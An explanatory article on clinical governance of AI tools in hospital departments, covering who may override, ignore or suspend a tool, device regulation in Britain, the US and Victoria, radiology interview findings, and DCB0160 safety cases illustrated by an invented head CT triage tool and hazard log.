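# Clinical governance of AI tools in hospital departments: accountability, override authority and error reporting

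## Clinical governance and the AI tools used in hospital departments

Clinical governance is the set of arrangements by which a hospital takes responsibility for the safety and quality of its care. They determine how staff report things that go wrong, who investigates, who compares a department's results with accepted standards, and who answers to the hospital's board for the outcome. Hospitals now have to extend these arrangements to artificial intelligence (AI) software that reads scans, predicts which patients will deteriorate, suggests diagnoses or drafts clinical notes.

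### Origins of the term

The British government brought the term "clinical governance" into official policy in December 1997, in a white paper on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Its consultation document *A First Class Service* (1998) defined the term more fully, as a framework that makes NHS organisations "accountable for continuously improving the quality of their services" and for safeguarding high standards of care. The wording deliberately recalled corporate governance. *Clinical governance and the drive for quality improvement in the new NHS* (Scally and Donaldson, 1998) explains that corporate governance grew out of the Cadbury report on failed standards in business. Finance and activity targets had come to dominate NHS board meetings, while well-publicised failures in breast and cervical cancer screening had made the quality of care a matter of public confidence.

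The reform was meant to make the chief executive of each NHS trust (the body that runs one or more hospitals) answerable for the quality of care, put a senior clinician in charge of the system day to day, and have boards take reports on quality as seriously as the monthly accounts. In one of the government's examples, a hospital's patients get more urinary infections than average. The governance committee looks for the reason, perhaps finds poor catheter technique, arranges training and then checks whether the infection rate falls. An AI tool that misses too many abnormal scans calls for much the same steps, but the hospital usually cannot correct the software itself and depends on the manufacturer, the company that makes the tool and places it on the market.

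### From the department's meeting to the national regulator

Departments, or groups of departments, handle routine clinical governance in meetings. Allanson (2025), in *Clinical Governance*, a guide for NHS trusts, recommends that clinical directors, governance leads, matrons and pharmacists meet regularly, perhaps monthly, to review incidents, complaints and risks, follow up audits, and escalate serious or recurring problems. Under Harrogate and District NHS Foundation Trust's *Terms of reference quality of care template* (2016), the departmental group also keeps a register of the department's risks and receives reports on trends in incidents. These trends are important for an AI tool because each radiologist sees only some of its misses, and the meeting is the first place where anyone can see the pattern.

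Radiology departments also hold learning meetings, where staff discuss anonymised errors and near misses. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a consultation draft, sets a minimum of six a year and adds a strand for events that arise between a human reader and an AI tool. The college wants to bar hospitals from using records of these meetings in any investigation, complaint or performance review. A radiologist who brings a missed finding to a meeting therefore still has to report it through the governance route.

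Hospital-wide committees sit above the department, and the board sits above them and bears final responsibility. Outside the hospital, separate national bodies oversee care and products. The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and the care they give in England, while the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices across the United Kingdom and so deals largely with manufacturers. Neither takes over the duty of the hospital or health service that puts a tool into use. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA reminded trusts that they remain responsible for deploying such products safely.

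The Australian state of Victoria divides the work in a similar way. Under the Victorian Department of Health's *Artificial Intelligence in Victorian Public Health Services*, the state sets minimum requirements that a health service must meet before it uses AI, and the health service then governs each tool in proportion to its risk. The Therapeutic Goods Administration remains the separate national regulator of devices.

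An AI tool's safety depends partly on where it is used, because the same software can perform differently with another hospital's scanners, patients and working habits. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in 2025, built its recommendations around that problem. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade press summary, the commission wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to hold distinct responsibilities. It also wants sales contracts to record which party controls which risk, so that frontline staff do not bear all the responsibility once a tool is in use. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The response commits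 the government to a programme of work but does not by itself change the law that hospitals follow today.

### What the tools do to care

For governance, it is more useful to sort AI tools by what happens to the patient's care once the output appears than by the form of the output, as engineers tend to do. HIQA's *Evidence review to inform the development of National Guidance* (2026), from Ireland's health care standards body, lists eight forms of output, including labels, predictions, recommendations and generated text.

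| What the tool does | What changes in the patient's care | How a wrong result can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders a worklist | Clinicians read the same scans in a different order | An urgent scan waits behind routine ones |
| Marks a finding | The reader sees a label or outline on the image while deciding | The reader accepts a false mark, or looks less hard where there is none |
| Raises a risk alert | Staff get a prompt to examine or test a patient | A patient without an alert gets no visit; too many alerts wear staff down |
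| Drafts a report or note | A clinician edits text instead of writing it | An error or omission enters the record, and later clinicians rely on it |
| Issues a result that no clinician reads first | The result, order or referral takes effect directly | Nobody stands between the error and the patient |

One product can fall into several of these rows. An ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, belongs in the fourth row. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) includes a version that belongs in the fifth, because it also saves the transcript without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. The MHRA warns that manufacturers can add such functions quickly because the underlying language models are so flexible. A department therefore has to classify each function of a tool's current version.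 In imaging, the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) asks departments to agree at the start where in the patient's pathway the tool will act, and who will and will not use it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 entries on its public list of AI-enabled medical devices at the update of 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list shows what companies may market in the United States. It is a poor guide to hospital use, since a hospital may run dozens of the listed products or none, and it leaves out software that is not a device, such as many scribes. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reports growing deployment in stroke imaging, chest X-rays and musculoskeletal imaging, and NHS England reports the same for scribes, but neither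 gives a percentage for use. Up to 90% of NHS radiology departments send some of their scans to outside firms for reporting, according to the Royal College, so the person who reads a flagged scan may not work for the hospital that installed the tool.

### An invented example: the head CT tool

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's radiology department performs 200 head CT scans each week, 10 of which show bleeding. An AI tool analyses each scan as it arrives and moves any with suspected bleeding to the top of the reading list. A radiologist still reads all 200 scans and writes every report, so the tool changes only how long each patient waits for a reading. The wait matters because a patient with bleeding in the head may need treatment within the hour.

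The tool can fail by leaving a scan with a bleed in its ordinary place in the queue, or by moving a scan without one to the top, where it delays the rest. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Software that never flagged anything would classify 190 of the 200 scans correctly, or 95%, but would miss every bleed. The department therefore needs to know both the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of the 10 bleeds it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of the other 190 scans it correctly leaves alone. Because bleeds are so uncommon, even a tool with 90% specificity would wrongly move 19 scans a week to the top, and radiologists would see about two false flags for every true one.

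### Overriding, ignoring and suspending

A radiologist who says "I don't go by the AI" could mean any of several things, and hospitals need to keep them apart.

A clinician overrides a result by considering it and deciding differently. In the invented department, a radiologist opens a flagged scan, recognises the bright area as calcium rather than blood, and reports no bleeding. This decision belongs to the clinician reading the scan or treating the patient, because it depends on evidence about one patient and often cannot wait. Likewise, NHS England holds users of AI scribes responsible for checking and approving the text before anyone relies on it. When a tool reorders the reading list, however, the radiologist can override a flag only after the scan has moved ahead of others, and nobody can correct the tool's failure to flag a bleed until someone opens the scan.

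Ignoring a result means leaving it unread or taking no action on it. For example, a radiologist who reads scans in order of arrival and never looks at the flags is ignoring them. This can look like overriding, because in both cases care departs from the tool's output, but when a result is ignored, no one has weighed it and the record is unlikely to contain a reason. The department should decide in advance whether staff may leave certain kinds of result unread, including which flags need a response, from whom, and how soon. A clinician is badly placed to decide this alone during a shift, because colleagues elsewhere may be assuming that someone acts on every flag.

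Suspending the tool takes it out of use for all patients, temporarily or permanently. One missed bleed among the week's ten may be bad luck, but four would be alarming, and only someone with the whole department's figures can tell which has happened. Suspension also delays the reading of scans with bleeds that the tool would have moved up the list, an effect the individual reader may not see. The decision therefore belongs to the hospital, acting through people it has named beforehand. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to agree a procedure for immediate and significant safety concerns before they deploy a tool, and to stop using the tool if such a concern arises until the manufacturer supplies a remedy. Any member of staff can raise the concern that starts the procedure.

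Confusing the power to override an AI tool's result with the power to suspend the tool has consequences. A radiologist who stops trusting the head CT tool and ignores it has in effect suspended it for part of the list, without warning the colleagues and emergency doctors who still rely on it. A manager who answers every complaint by saying that clinicians can override the tool may keep running software that the hospital ought to switch off. Where no clinician reads the result before it is acted on, nobody can override it in time, so the power to suspend the tool is far more important.

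### AI that is a medical device and AI that is not

An AI medical device is AI software whose intended medical purpose brings it under medical device law. In Great Britain, that means the manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA judges that intention from the labelling, instructions and promotional material, including websites and sales presentations. Neither the technology inside the product nor its presence in a hospital determines whether it qualifies. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if the company makes medical claims for it elsewhere.

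In the MHRA's examples, software is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check, drafts a discharge letter from existing records, or proposes codes for conditions that someone named aloud. Software that suggests diagnoses of its own is a device. Two of the examples describe scribes with identical functions, but one is a device solely because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

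The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors in medical specialties, objected to this in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. It argued that a summary is never mere transcription, because the software decides what is important enough to include, and that similar products may now face different rules depending on how companies market them. The two identical scribes support the second point. On the first, the MHRA relies on the clinician's review, so the disagreement is about how much a review can catch. A clinician can see a wrong drug name on the screen but will notice a missing symptom only if they remember the patient mentioning it, so the college's worry seems best founded for omissions.

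American law uses a different test for whether software is a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that software for supporting clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition if it meets four criteria, which the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory paraphrases in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The software must not analyse medical images or signals; it must work with patient data or general medical information; it must support the professional's judgement without replacing it; and the clinician must be able to review the reasoning behind each recommendation. The head CT tool fails the first criterion, so it is a device in the United States. It is also a device in Great Britain if, as the example supposes, its manufacturer sells it to detect signs of bleeding.

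The manufacturer of a device has a legal duty of post-market surveillance, which means collecting safety information about the product in use and acting on it. A serious error may then have to be reported to the manufacturer and the device regulator as well as in the hospital's own incident system. That duty does not apply to a scribe that is not a device, so the hospital has to rely more on its own reporting and its contract with the supplier. The Royal College of Physicians expects responsibility for harm to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts as a result.

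Device status does not guarantee close scrutiny. In Great Britain, an outside body must certify devices in Class IIa and above, but manufacturers have placed many AI products in Class I, the lowest class, on their own assessment. According to HTN, the national commission concluded that some of these products may need more oversight before hospitals use them, and recommended a clearer definition of a device. A product's status can also change after purchase, when an update gives an AI scribe a new function. NHS England therefore expects trusts to review such changes and to secure contracts that let them audit the supplier and manage each update of the AI model.

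## Who is accountable for an AI tool inside a hospital

A hospital is accountable for the AI tools it uses, but only certain people can notice that a head CT tool is missing bleeds or have it switched off. Accountability therefore extends through a chain of roles, from the clinician who sees the tool's output to the hospital's board. Each person needs information and authority to match their share of the responsibility. A department lead cannot fairly be held accountable for the tool's performance without seeing its performance figures and having the power to act on them.

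### From the clinician to the board

Hospitals differ in their job titles and how they divide the work, and published guidance leaves much of this open. The following arrangement is inferred from the usual lines of authority in a hospital.

The clinician using the tool decides what to do for an individual patient, and so needs to know what the tool is for, where it performs badly and whether it is running that day. Under the Victorian Department of Health's *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services*, hospitals in Victoria, Australia, should train users on each tool's limits and how to escalate a concern. Clinicians may override a result but may not suspend the tool.

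The department's named lead looks after the tool day to day, monitoring its performance, collecting colleagues' error reports and dealing with the manufacturer. The lead should hear about suspected misses, software updates and changes that seem unrelated to the tool, such as a new scanner. In England the lead works with the clinical safety officer, the registered clinician who oversees clinical risk management for a health IT system. The lead can stop the tool only if the hospital has given them that power in writing.

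The clinical director runs the department and decides whether it wants the tool, how to organise work around it, and whether the lead gets paid time for the job. The director needs to see trends and serious errors, and can normally end the department's own use of a tool but must warn any other department that depends on it.

An AI or digital oversight committee reviews AI tools across departments. It approves or refuses proposals, sets conditions and can withdraw approval later. It has to be told about new uses as well as incidents, because staff may start using a tool for something the committee never considered. A committee that meets once a month cannot respond to a problem overnight, so it cannot be the only body with the power to stop a tool.

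The medical director, the senior doctor on the executive team, sits above the committee, settles disputes between departments and can suspend any clinical tool in the hospital. The medical director should learn of every suspension, whoever ordered it, and of any serious harm. The board decides how much risk the hospital will accept and how much to spend on oversight, but does not choose individual tools. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, American guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, recommends that the board receive regular updates on the use of AI, its outcomes and possible adverse events. The board can direct executives to withdraw a tool, but someone else should already have acted by the time a problem appears in board papers.

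A hospital can also take on the manufacturer's responsibilities without intending to. The Victorian Department of Health's *Standards for the use of AI in Victorian Public Health Services* gives the example of a hospital that adds a machine learning algorithm to its portal for patients recovering from surgery, to warn clinicians when a patient deteriorates. If the algorithm is a separate product, its vendor must obtain regulatory approval. If the portal cannot work as intended without the algorithm, the hospital must obtain approval because it owns the portal.

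### Three models and how far they bind

Of the three models that public and professional bodies published between September 2025 and September 2026, the Victorian one comes closest to binding hospitals. The state's health department issued it in May 2026 as a set of linked documents for all public health services. The standards prohibit hospitals from using AI sold for a clinical purpose unless the product is on Australia's register of therapeutic goods or meets the conditions for exclusion or exemption. That largely restates national device law. The department uses "should" for most other duties, though not consistently. Under the standards, a hospital "should" assess a tool's safety before introducing it, but under the governance guidance, it "must" complete a minimum evaluation before any AI tool goes live. Neither document sets a penalty for falling short. Still, the department manages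 the state's public hospital system, and a hospital that skipped the evaluation would have trouble defending itself after an incident.

The American guidance has weaker backing. It comes from the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group whose members include industry. They drew on a survey of accredited hospitals and on earlier frameworks. Their recommendations have no regulatory force, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, but hospitals may still give some weight to an accreditor's advice. The two organisations plan more detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification programme.

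Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare is an independent advisory body without statutory powers. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, and its deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current regulatory framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, do not yet bind any hospital, though the government plans to coordinate work on them across the UK,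 according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026).

The commission also addressed a broader question. Its shared-responsibility model extends beyond the hospital to manufacturers and regulators, whereas the Victorian and American models deal mostly with what happens inside it. A weakness of sharing responsibility is that each party may assume another is handling the problem. *Aligning vision and reality*, Health Innovation Network's response to the findings from the call for evidence, argues that poorly defined responsibility is a bigger risk than shared responsibility. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body takes a similar position in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, supporting the shared model and welcoming the commission's insistence on clear lines of accountability. Both seem right,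 and the point applies equally within a single hospital.

### Deciding whether a tool comes in

Victoria gives hospitals the most detailed procedure for handling a proposal. It starts with five questions in a fixed order:

1. Is there a defined problem that would need solving even if the AI did not exist?
2. Is there a specific, measurable benefit that should appear within a reasonable time?
3. Can the hospital afford the tool and justify the cost?
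4. Can it deliver the project with the data, systems and staff it has or plans to have?
5. Is there an executive or clinical owner, and a realistic intention to change how people work?

A "no" to any of the first four questions ends the proposal, and a "no" to the fifth puts it on hold until someone takes responsibility for the tool. The fifth question matters most for accountability because it should keep a hospital from introducing a tool that nobody is responsible for.

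Staff then assess the risk by asking whether the product is a medical device, supports or performs a clinical task, automates a decision that people used to make, deals directly with patients, handles health data in new ways, or changes after installation. There is no pass mark; the hospital considers the answers together and treats an "unsure" as a reason to consult its specialists early. For the invented head CT tool, the answer is yes to the first two questions and arguably to the third, since the software now sets a reading order that staff used to set. Those answers should be enough to warrant the fuller of the department's two evaluations.

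Every tool, however low its risk, goes through the minimum evaluation. The hospital decides in advance how it will measure success and checks that the tool suits its own patients, because good results at another hospital are not enough. It considers privacy, cyber security, data handling and what to tell patients. It must also train staff, identify the points where a person must check the output, and plan how care will continue if the tool fails or is withdrawn. For higher-risk tools, the department endorses a longer checklist from the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, Bayside Health and Macquarie University, which adds questions about bias, explainability and clinical safety and which hospitals may apply in proportion to the risk. If a supplier adds AI to software already in use, the department expects the hospital to evaluate it as a new product, because otherwise AI could enter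 the hospital through a routine update without coming before the committee.

The Joint Commission and its partner are less specific about the governance structure. They want it to be formal, though not necessarily a new team. They also want one or more designated people with technical expertise, ideally in AI, to lead the introduction and use of tools across the organisation. Hospitals should record who monitors each tool and agree on the supplier's role in monitoring when they negotiate the contract. Whoever monitors a tool needs a direct channel to the supplier to learn of updates that require an unplanned check.

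The two models also differ on who should take part in these decisions. The Victorian department lists ten areas of expertise as a minimum, including clinicians from the relevant field, patients, executives, lawyers, ethicists, and specialists in cyber security and data. Hospitals may include some of these people as advisers instead of committee members. The American model has a similar list, but following it is optional.

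A small hospital will struggle to find all these people. Victoria allows small, regional and rural services to share oversight with their neighbours or a larger partner. Each hospital must still approve its own spending, carry out its own privacy and cyber security assessments, and give clinical approval through its own governance process. This division seems sensible because specialist knowledge about a product is more useful to other hospitals than knowledge of one hospital's working practices.

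The American guidance tells hospitals to scale monitoring to their setting and use existing structures, but it does not settle who does the work or pays for it. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, observe that in the United States it remains unclear who must set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. Periop Leader (2025), summarising their article, reports the concern that without a unified system for evaluating products, fragmented duties will fall on hospitals, with smaller ones hit hardest. In Britain, according to HTN, the National Commission wants health departments to develop an "AI readiness toolbox" for hospitals to assess themselves. Hospitals would share their methods and risk controls, and in return could consult a collection of other hospitals' practices. The commission also suggests that hospitals that demonstrate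 readiness could receive some products before full authorisation. This might widen the gap between large and small hospitals unless the toolbox helps small ones catch up.

### What radiology staff report

The best evidence on how hospitals divide these duties in practice comes from interviews. For *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (2025), Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson interviewed 22 people between March 2024 and March 2025, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Eight were radiologists and eight were radiation oncologists, a category that in this study includes medical physicists and clinical scientists. The others were three clinical researchers, two people from industry and a former regulator. Fifteen had worked on AI governance in their hospital, a professional society or both. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts.

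Practice varied widely across the 15 institutions in the sample, and about as much in Britain as in America, even though the NHS is more centralised. An American medical physicist said that their hospital was still developing its AI policy and had no such policy in active use. A radiologist at another American academic centre recalled realising that the department had five tools and was "not really tracking quality for any of these". The radiologist thought AI had escaped notice because it arrived piece by piece, and contrasted it with a new CT scanner, which nobody would expect an untrained radiologist to operate.

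Most participants placed final responsibility for the outcome on the clinician, typically whoever had signed or acted on the report. A few named the hospital or mentioned sharing responsibility with the vendor. Participants were much less sure who should check a tool's performance over time. Some named the department, while others preferred the NHS or an independent body. One American radiologist outside the academic centres said the hospital lacked resources and so trusted vendors to report how well their tools performed. A clinician may then answer for errors they had neither the knowledge nor the control to prevent. Ganesh and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", meaning the position of a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails.

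Much of the governance work depended on volunteers. Staff set up committees out of goodwill, medical students or trainee doctors sometimes did the testing, and some British participants had applied for short-term grants to fund the work. A hospital that relies on volunteers can lose its monitoring when one person changes jobs, though it may still have a committee on paper. The number of committees would therefore be a poor measure of how many hospitals have working governance.

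One British radiologist described cases very similar to the invented head CT example. The AI had marked a haemorrhage, a radiologist had found none, and the treating clinician, who could also see the AI result, either acted on it or questioned the radiologist's opinion. The British radiologist had heard of a physician who insisted on a call to a neuroradiologist at another centre in the middle of the night to confirm that there was no bleed. The hospital had either chosen to show the tool's output to doctors outside radiology or never made a decision about it. The committee should make that choice, because it affects more than one department.

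The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, conferences, social media and referrals from other participants, and they favoured people with governance experience. All but one of the American participants came from academic medical centres. The sample included no staff from poorly resourced hospitals and no IT professionals. One researcher coded the interviews, and a co-author checked two of them. The interviews also predate all three published models. The sample leans towards well-resourced hospitals and people who care about governance, so the gaps are probably no smaller elsewhere, but that is an inference.

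### Central committee or department

A British clinical scientist in the study said that monitoring hundreds of tools would be a big job, and did not know whether a central group or each department should do it.

The first argument for a central committee is the number and variety of tools. Several departments may use the same AI scribe, and only someone who oversees them all will see that it makes the same mistake in each. Experts in privacy law or statistics are too scarce for every department to have its own. A central committee is also less likely to be attached to a product than the consultant who asked for it. Specialists tend to write rules for the tools they know. One American physicist in the study complained that radiologists concentrated on software that detects abnormalities and physicists on image acquisition.

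Supporters of departmental control can reply that a committee does not see the errors. Radiologists discover a bleed the head CT tool missed when they open the scan, and they know whether a new scanner or a change in the night rota might explain the miss. Central control can also produce paperwork without much oversight. A British radiation oncologist told the researchers that so much effort goes into initial approval that later monitoring becomes an afterthought, and that departments are surprised to be asked for monthly reports.

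Committees disagree about their role. Some act as gatekeepers and reject tools they do not expect to be useful. An American participant said that their committee rarely refused anything and instead sent proposals back for better documentation, partly for fear that staff would bypass a committee that refused too forcefully. That danger is real when clinicians can open the software in a web browser. However, a permissive committee risks eventually letting every proposal through.

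Ganesh and colleagues did not measure whether either arrangement catches more errors, so the choice rests on argument. The two sides are mostly discussing different tasks, which a hospital can divide between the committee and the department. The committee is better placed to approve tools, keep the list of those in use and set the minimum checks, while the department is better placed to carry out those checks and act first when something looks wrong. The Victorian Department of Health allows this division. It prescribes no structure but insists that the committees and roles a hospital chooses have the authority to assess tools and responsibility for monitoring them.

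### Who may suspend a tool

None of the three models specifies which post has the authority to take a tool out of use in an emergency. Victoria's comes nearest. The Victorian Department of Health's *Roles, Responsibilities and Escalation Pathways for AI in Victorian Public Health Services* assigns decisions to continue, modify or discontinue a tool to the hospital's governance arrangements and the "approved executive or clinical owner", but it does so in a passage on whether the tool still delivers its expected benefits, which is a matter for periodic review. For safety concerns, it refers hospitals to their existing incident and escalation processes, which may not identify anyone with authority over software. It specifies how to report incidents and unregistered devices, including the addresses to contact, but not who can suspend a tool.

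The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI call for a designated lead, named parties to monitor tools, and reports of continuing errors to the hospital's leadership. They do not state that any of these people may switch a tool off. According to HTN, the National Commission assigns duties to organisations and professions but not to individual posts. It also wants stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, but a regulator acting against a manufacturer is likely to move more slowly than a hospital responding to a cluster of missed bleeds.

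Leaving the choice to hospitals makes some sense, since a post that exists in a large teaching hospital may not exist in a rural one. But a hospital can follow any of the three models closely and still have nobody with clear authority to stop a tool, and staff may then improvise. A British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that some practitioners had turned off a stroke detection tool because nobody had consulted them before it arrived. The models would be more useful if they required each hospital to name a person and a deputy for every tool, but let the hospital choose the posts.

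### Responsibility for the invented head CT tool

The table shows one way the invented hospital could assign responsibility for its tool. The named lead is a consultant radiologist, and the consultant on call deputises at night and at weekends. Either can decide alone to pause the tool, but a more senior person or body must approve its return to use, so that someone else reviews the decision to pause it.

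| Who | Decides | Must hear about | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reading the scan | Whether the scan shows a bleed, with or without a flag | The tool's known weaknesses, outages and updates | The effect of a wrong flag on this patient's report, but not the tool |
| Named lead, or the consultant on call | Whether a run of missed bleeds or false flags needs action | Every suspected miss, software updates, scanner changes | The tool for all patients, until the clinical director reviews the pause on the next working day |
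| Clinical director of radiology | How the department organises its reading around the tool, and whether a short pause ends or continues | Every pause, monthly performance figures, serious errors | The tool, until the oversight committee meets |
| AI oversight committee | Whether the tool comes into use, who sees its flags, and whether it returns after a long suspension | Proposed new uses, major updates, the results of monitoring | The tool for good, by withdrawing approval |
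| Medical director | Disputes, for example if radiology wants to stop the tool and the emergency department wants to keep it | Any suspension and any serious harm | This or any other clinical AI tool, at once |
| Board | How much risk the hospital accepts, and how much it spends on monitoring | Regular summaries of use, outcomes and serious incidents | The hospital's use of the tool, by instructing its executives |

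## The safety case: setting limits before the tool is used

The people with the power to stop the head CT tool need to know what would justify stopping it, and the hospital should work that out before the tool sorts its first scan. England has a formal method for this, set out in two national Data Coordination Board (DCB) standards that require an assessment of how a health IT system could harm patients. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation deploying the system.

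Each assessment produces a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm patients, with the controls and remaining risk for each. The safety case builds on this log and is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, followed by the railways, the military and petrochemical plants, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a research protocol. The protocol contrasts them with compliance checks, in which a product counts as safe once it meets a list of technical requirements. A hospital writing a safety case has to explain why the risks are acceptable in its own setting, so the manufacturer's certificate is not enough.

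### Which tools the standards cover

Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, a mental health and learning disability trust, sets out how it follows DCB0160 in its *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023). Staff ask five questions about a new product, including whether it maintains part of the clinical record and whether wrong information from it could mislead a professional. If any answer is yes, the product needs a safety case. An ambient scribe therefore needs one even if it is not a medical device.

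NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official entry for DCB0160, extends the standard to medical devices. But Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains in the guidance *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that device software is covered only if it works within a health IT system or forms part of one. The hypothetical head CT tool reorders the department's electronic reading list, so it is presumably covered. The same algorithm built into the scanner would fall outside the standards, although it could miss the same bleeds.

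Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current clinical risk management standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. This generally means taking them into account and having a good reason to depart from them. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* goes further, describing compliance as legally required and telling hospitals not to adopt a technology that does not comply. Parliament has since strengthened the Act, which now allows standards to be made binding on both hospitals and IT suppliers. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says future versions are likely to use these powers.

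### From the safety officer to approval

The process starts with the clinical safety officer. TEWV requires the officer to be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management, and does not give the officer delivery targets that could conflict with safety advice. The officer recommends whether a system should go live or stay in use, but senior managers make the decision and remain accountable for it.

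The officer then asks the manufacturer for its hazard log and safety case report. Shahidipour explains that the manufacturer must share the report but can withhold most of its risk file under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices. Reading the report is essential because the manufacturer may have left some of the controls to the hospital. If the manufacturer of the head CT tool had assumed that someone reads every unflagged scan within the hour, and the hospital never noticed the assumption, that safeguard would not be in place.

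The next step is a workshop to identify hazards. At TEWV, the manufacturer demonstrates the system to clinicians, IT staff, project staff and patients or carers. The group breaks the work into separate tasks and uses a set of prompts to identify what could go wrong in each, why, and what already prevents it.

The team then scores each hazard for the severity of the harm and its likelihood. TEWV asks for a realistic estimate, since almost any software fault could kill someone in extraordinary circumstances. It uses the same matrix that appears in the safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a specification for shared care records:

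| Severity of harm | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 1 is acceptable. A score of 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit. A score of 3 is undesirable, and the hospital may accept it only if the risk cannot practically be reduced further. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable.

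Every hazard gets an initial score, based only on the safeguards that are normal in that setting, and a remaining score, which also takes account of the controls the hospital adds. TEWV gives priority to the controls most likely to work on the ward or in the department, and checks whether a new control creates hazards of its own. Before the system goes live, the officer traces each control to evidence that it exists, such as a test result, a record of the settings or training material.

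The officer summarises this in the safety case, which lists the product and configuration assessed, the main hazards, the checks on the controls and the remaining risk. At TEWV, the chief clinical information officer and the clinical safety officer approve it before it goes to the trust's governance groups. Because the safety officer also wrote it, only the chief clinical information officer and the governance groups can challenge it independently.

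When a system's remaining risk is high, the matrix makes reduction mandatory, but TEWV still allows the system to proceed in exceptional cases if managers conclude that its clinical benefit justifies the risk. The exception is reasonable for a tool that prevents more harm than it causes, but a hospital keen to launch a product could use it too readily.

### A missed bleed in the hazard log

Suppose the invented head CT tool has a sensitivity of 90%. Of the department's ten bleeds a week it then misses about one, or roughly 50 a year. The hospital might record the hazard like this:

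| Entry | Invented hazard log |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool does not flag a scan that shows bleeding, and the scan stays low on the reading list |
| Cause | The bleed is small or unusual, or movement has blurred the image; flagged scans then go ahead of it |
| Effect | The patient waits too long for treatment and may die or suffer permanent disability |
| Initial score | Major severity, high likelihood: 4, unacceptable |
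| Controls | An alarm sounds for any emergency head CT still unread after 45 minutes; the emergency doctor can move a scan to the top by telephone, whatever the tool's result; the list never labels an unflagged scan "clear"; staff learn that the tool misses about one bleed in ten |
| Remaining score | Major severity, low likelihood: 3, undesirable |
| Owner | The named lead, a consultant radiologist |

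The severity is "major" because the matrix puts the death or permanent disability of one patient in that category. The controls make it less likely that a patient waits long enough to come to harm, but they don't change the severity, since a bleed is just as dangerous after the hospital installs an alarm. Even at low likelihood the score is 3, and the hospital could reach 2 only by arguing that the chance of harm is negligible, which would be difficult with 50 missed bleeds a year. The hospital therefore has to explain why it cannot practicably do more. Someone at the workshop should ask, for instance, why the alarm is set at 45 minutes and not 30. The answer may be that more alarms would interrupt radiologists in the middle of other urgent scans, a hazard that needs its own entry.

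The likelihood score depends on what the team counts as a case. "High" means that harm is very possible and reasonably expected in most cases, while "low" means that it will not occur on the great majority of occasions. The definitions do not specify whether a case is one scan, one missed bleed or one year of use. The invented hospital counted by the year and expected that, without extra controls, at least one patient would come to serious harm in most years. A team that counted by the missed bleed could reasonably have chosen "low", because most of these patients would still be treated in time, and would have had an initial risk rating of 3 without adding any controls. The team should therefore record the basis of its estimate next to the score in the log.

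A fault that affected many patients would need a separate entry. If a software update made the tool miss most bleeds, several patients could die, and the matrix classes multiple deaths as "catastrophic". The score would be at least 3, however unlikely the fault was.

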